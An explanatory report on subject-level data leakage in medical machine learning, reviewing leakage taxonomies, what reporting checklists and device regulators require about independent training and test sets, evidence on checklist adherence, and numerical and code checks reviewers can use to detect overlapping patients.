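Misleading cues can also remain when a model is tested at a new hospital. In Altman's data, people with Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome were much younger than the others in both collections. Their median age was 48 in Germany, compared with 61 for the others, and 47 in China, compared with 62. A model that partly relied on signs of youth could therefore do well in both countries. To detect this, developers would have to compare patients with other people of the same age.

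## What reporting standards and regulators ask for

Readers can judge a test score only if the paper reports whose records were in each set. Several checklists now include an item on how authors divided their data, but few state explicitly that all of a person's records belong in the same set.

### Where the leak fits among others

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious link between a model's inputs and the label that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They sort leaks into eight types, in three groups:

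- The training and test sets are not cleanly separated. There may be no test set at all, or researchers may have prepared the two sets together, selected features on both, or left duplicates in the data.
- The model uses an input it should not have, such as a prescription for blood pressure drugs when the task is to predict high blood pressure.
- The test set does not match the cases that the paper makes claims about. It may contain data from before the training period, depend on the training data, or be an unrepresentative sample.

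A record-level split belongs to the third group, under dependence between training and test samples. Kapoor and Narayanan call having the same people in both sets an extreme but common case of this dependence. One of their examples is a study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but tested the model on patients from the training set.

The taxonomy does not count dependence between training and test data as leakage when the claim is about data with the same dependence, as with a blood pressure monitor calibrated for each user. It defines the error as a mismatch between the split and the claim, so a reviewer has to read both.

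*Achieving Reproducibility in EEG-Based Machine Learning* (Kinahan, Saidi and colleagues, 2024) classifies leakage differently. It puts the splitting of one EEG trial across the training and test sets in the first group, as a failure of separation. The difference can matter when authors fill in a form, because someone who takes separation to be about records can honestly report that no record is in both sets, even if every person is.

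Kapoor and Narayanan drew on 22 earlier reviews, which had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 41 reviews that had found leakage in 648 papers across 30 fields. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of those papers.

These totals cover every type of leak. Eleven of the 41 reviews list dependence between training and test data, and eight of those list no other problem. Those eight account for 108 papers, some on molecular biology or satellite images, where the shared unit is unlikely to be a person.

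The true number is certainly higher. Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound because fields use different words for the same mistake, which made a systematic search impossible, and because most of the reviews did not examine the papers' code. Their list also leaves out the review by Saeb and colleagues.

### What each checklist asks

Five documents are especially relevant to medical data. TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists what authors should report about a clinical prediction model, and PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge whether such a study is sound. REFORMS (2024) has 32 questions for any science that uses machine learning. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) updated a 2020 checklist after two rounds of surveys of a 72-person panel. Kinahan and colleagues proposed an EEG model card, a short summary to accompany a published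 model.

| Document | What it asks about the split | Does it ask for separate people? |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Items 12a and 12c: how the data were divided and the model validated. Item 21: the number of participants in each analysis | Only in the glossary, which says that participants should not overlap |
| PROBAST+AI | Question 4.5 on evaluation: is there evidence that a data split avoided leakage? | In the glossary. A "no" to question 4.5 flags possible bias |
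| *REFORMS* | Item 6b: how the authors dealt with dependencies or duplicates between the sets | As an example of what to report |
| CLAIM, 2024 update | Item 20: the level at which the sets are disjoint. Item 2: the same information in the abstract | Yes, "generally" at the level of the patient or higher |
| EEG model card | The cross-validation strategy | Not on the card. The paper says that leaving one subject out is often recommended for diagnosis |

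The five are binding only if a journal, funder or regulator requires them. Most also ask for a description of the method but leave the choice of method to researchers. TRIPOD+AI states that it does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model. A paper could therefore use a record-level split, report it, and satisfy every item. Readers could at least discount the score, but a high compliance rate is not evidence that the score is right.

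CLAIM has the clearest wording. Under item 20, authors should state whether the sets are separate at the level of the patient, the series of images or the single image, and the item includes guidance on which level is usually right. Authors answer each item with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and Tejani and colleagues encourage them to explain any "no" or "not applicable". But an author who splits by image and reports it can still answer "yes", because the item only requires a description.

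CLAIM also advises authors who use public data to keep to established splits, so that others can compare results. This could perpetuate subject leakage in those splits. The standard split of the MIT-BIH heartbeat data, for example, has recordings from the same man in both the training and test sets.

One item in the REFORMS checklist, hosted by Princeton University, gives the example of keeping different samples from the same patient in one partition. The item before it calls for authors to justify their claim that preprocessing and modelling used only the training data, which rules out selecting features on the full dataset.

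Item 21 of TRIPOD+AI may be the most useful for detecting whether the same people appear in more than one data set. It calls for the number of participants used to develop, tune and evaluate the model, and readers can often find an overlap by checking whether those numbers add up to more than the total number of participants. The TRIPOD+AI item on clusters gives hospitals and countries as examples but does not mention repeated records from one person.

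PROBAST+AI comes closest to testing whether the split was sound, but its wording leaves a gap for cross-validation. Question 4.5 is about dividing data into training and test sets. Cross-validation comes under question 4.6, which is about whether the researchers repeated every step of model development within it. They could do that and still have the same person's data in both the training and test folds, so an assessor should apply question 4.5 to cross-validation as well. When a paper doesn't report how the data were split, the assessor can answer "no information". Even after a "no", the assessor decides the overall rating by judgement.

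The EEG card is the weakest of the five on this point. Kinahan and colleagues include a filled-in example for a hypothetical program that detects imagined hand movements. They list 500 trials from four people, one-second segments, five-fold cross-validation, and evaluation data from a separate recording session. They do not say whether the evaluation data came from the same four people, or whether the folds divide people, trials or segments. Each user has to calibrate the program, so testing it on known users might be appropriate, but a reader cannot tell whether the example does this.

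Their own experiment shows why the unit matters even within one person. They gave random labels to EEG samples from a single person. A classifier scored 50% when each sample was labelled independently, and 88% when neighbouring samples usually shared a label, because it could then score well by recognising samples recorded close together in time.

Reviewers also can't rely on the term "subject-wise" to know how a study split its data. Kinahan and colleagues use it for dividing a single person's data into training and test sets, which is close to the opposite of what Saeb and colleagues mean by it.

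### Regulators

Medical device regulators ask for independent training and test sets more directly than most of the checklists do. In October 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice. The fourth is that the two sets should be independent, and that developers should consider and address possible sources of dependence, including patients, data acquisition and sites. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which agencies coordinate their rules, kept this principle in its own version of January 2025.

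The mention of sites and data acquisition goes further than a subject-level split, because it also covers hospital and equipment effects.

The principles are advice, as is FDA guidance in general. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they kept test data independent of development data. A regulator can question a company further before clearing a device, whereas the reader of a paper usually has only what was published. Technical standards for particular devices may not help either, as EC57 shows.

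### Whether checklists change practice

The best evidence on how closely papers follow reporting standards comes from medical imaging. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Koçak et al., 2025) pooled earlier reviews that had scored papers against the 2020 version of CLAIM. The median paper among the 421 covered reported 68% of the applicable items.

Papers published after the checklist came out had higher compliance than earlier ones (p = 0.004). This is weak evidence that the checklist caused the improvement, because reporting may have been getting better anyway. If more and more authors were using the checklist, one might expect compliance to keep rising, but it showed no upward trend in the years after 2020.

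Reviewers marked the item on the level of the split "not applicable" for at least half of the papers, although it should apply to nearly any study that divides a dataset. Some of the papers may have tested a finished product on new patients, with no split to describe, and others may have had one image per patient. Reviewers may also have marked the item "not applicable" when a paper didn't report the level of its split, which would make compliance look better than it was. This is hard to check because only three of the 28 reviews with several readers measured how well the readers agreed.

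Reporting of that item improved between 1997 and 2024, but it was not one of the three items with a clear rise after 2020. More than half of the papers to which the items applied left out the characteristics of the patients in each set, and more than half gave no measure of statistical uncertainty.

Weak enforcement may be part of the reason. Koçak and colleagues cite research showing that imaging journals rarely require authors to use an AI checklist. For TRIPOD+AI, *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a scoring system that should allow similar measurements.

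Model cards have spread further. Kinahan and colleagues cite an analysis of 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Models with cards made up 44% of the total and received over 90% of the downloads, but developers frequently omitted the important sections on evaluation and limitations.

Kapoor and Narayanan proposed a more demanding form, the model info sheet. Authors answer 21 questions to argue that the training and test sets are separate, that every input is legitimate and that the test set matches the scientific claim. Kapoor and Narayanan tried the sheet on four papers about predicting civil wars and concluded that it would have exposed the leak in each. This is a lenient test, since they already knew what was wrong with the papers. They also acknowledge that authors can fill in the sheet incorrectly and nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

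### What a reviewer can check

A paper that never states its split may still contain enough numbers to reveal it.

1. Add up the people. If a study has 40 participants and reports 40 in training and 38 in testing, at least 38 are in both sets. If the numbers add up to exactly 40 and everyone was used, nobody is in both.
2. Compare the folds with the people. Ten folds cannot be made from eight people without dividing someone's records. Saeb and colleagues used this rule in their review. Having fewer folds than people proves nothing, because a random split can have any number of folds.
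3. Compare the test set with one person's records. If everyone supplied at least 300 segments and the test set has 200, then no one's records are all in the test set. Unless the researchers discarded the remaining segments, every test person is also in the training data.
4. Look for proportions that are too neat. People seldom supply equal numbers of records, so holding out whole people rarely gives an exact percentage.

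The last check can be surprisingly informative. The Oxford voice dataset has 195 recordings from 32 people, so if everyone supplied six or seven, 29 people supplied six and three supplied seven. A random 80/20 split of the recordings puts exactly 39 in the test set. To get 39 by holding out whole people, a researcher must hold out six, including all three who supplied seven. The probability of drawing such a group at random is

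C(29, 3) / C(32, 6) = 3,654 / 906,192 ≈ 0.4%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. A paper that reports 39 test recordings has therefore very probably split by recording, unless the authors chose the people to reach that number.

Released code can show more reliably how the data were split. In Python, `KFold` and `train_test_split` both split records without regard to who they came from. `KFold` accepts a list of groups but does not use it, so passing it person identifiers does not keep each person's records together. If the authors used `GroupKFold`, the reviewer needs to check that each group is a person and not a file, a visit or one eye. If the data are also available, the reviewer can test for overlap most directly by comparing the person identifiers in the two sets.

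Some leaks can't be detected without the code. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in four of the 12 civil war papers that had shared complete code and data. Those four were the only ones to claim that complex models beat simple ones. Princeton University notes that nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers. Leaks can also go unnoticed in leading journals. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited more than 600 times before anyone found its leak.

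If neither the paper nor the code shows whether the data were split by person, a reviewer can ask the authors how many people have records in more than one set. The authors can work this out in minutes if they kept person identifiers. Without those identifiers, they cannot show that they tested the model on new people.
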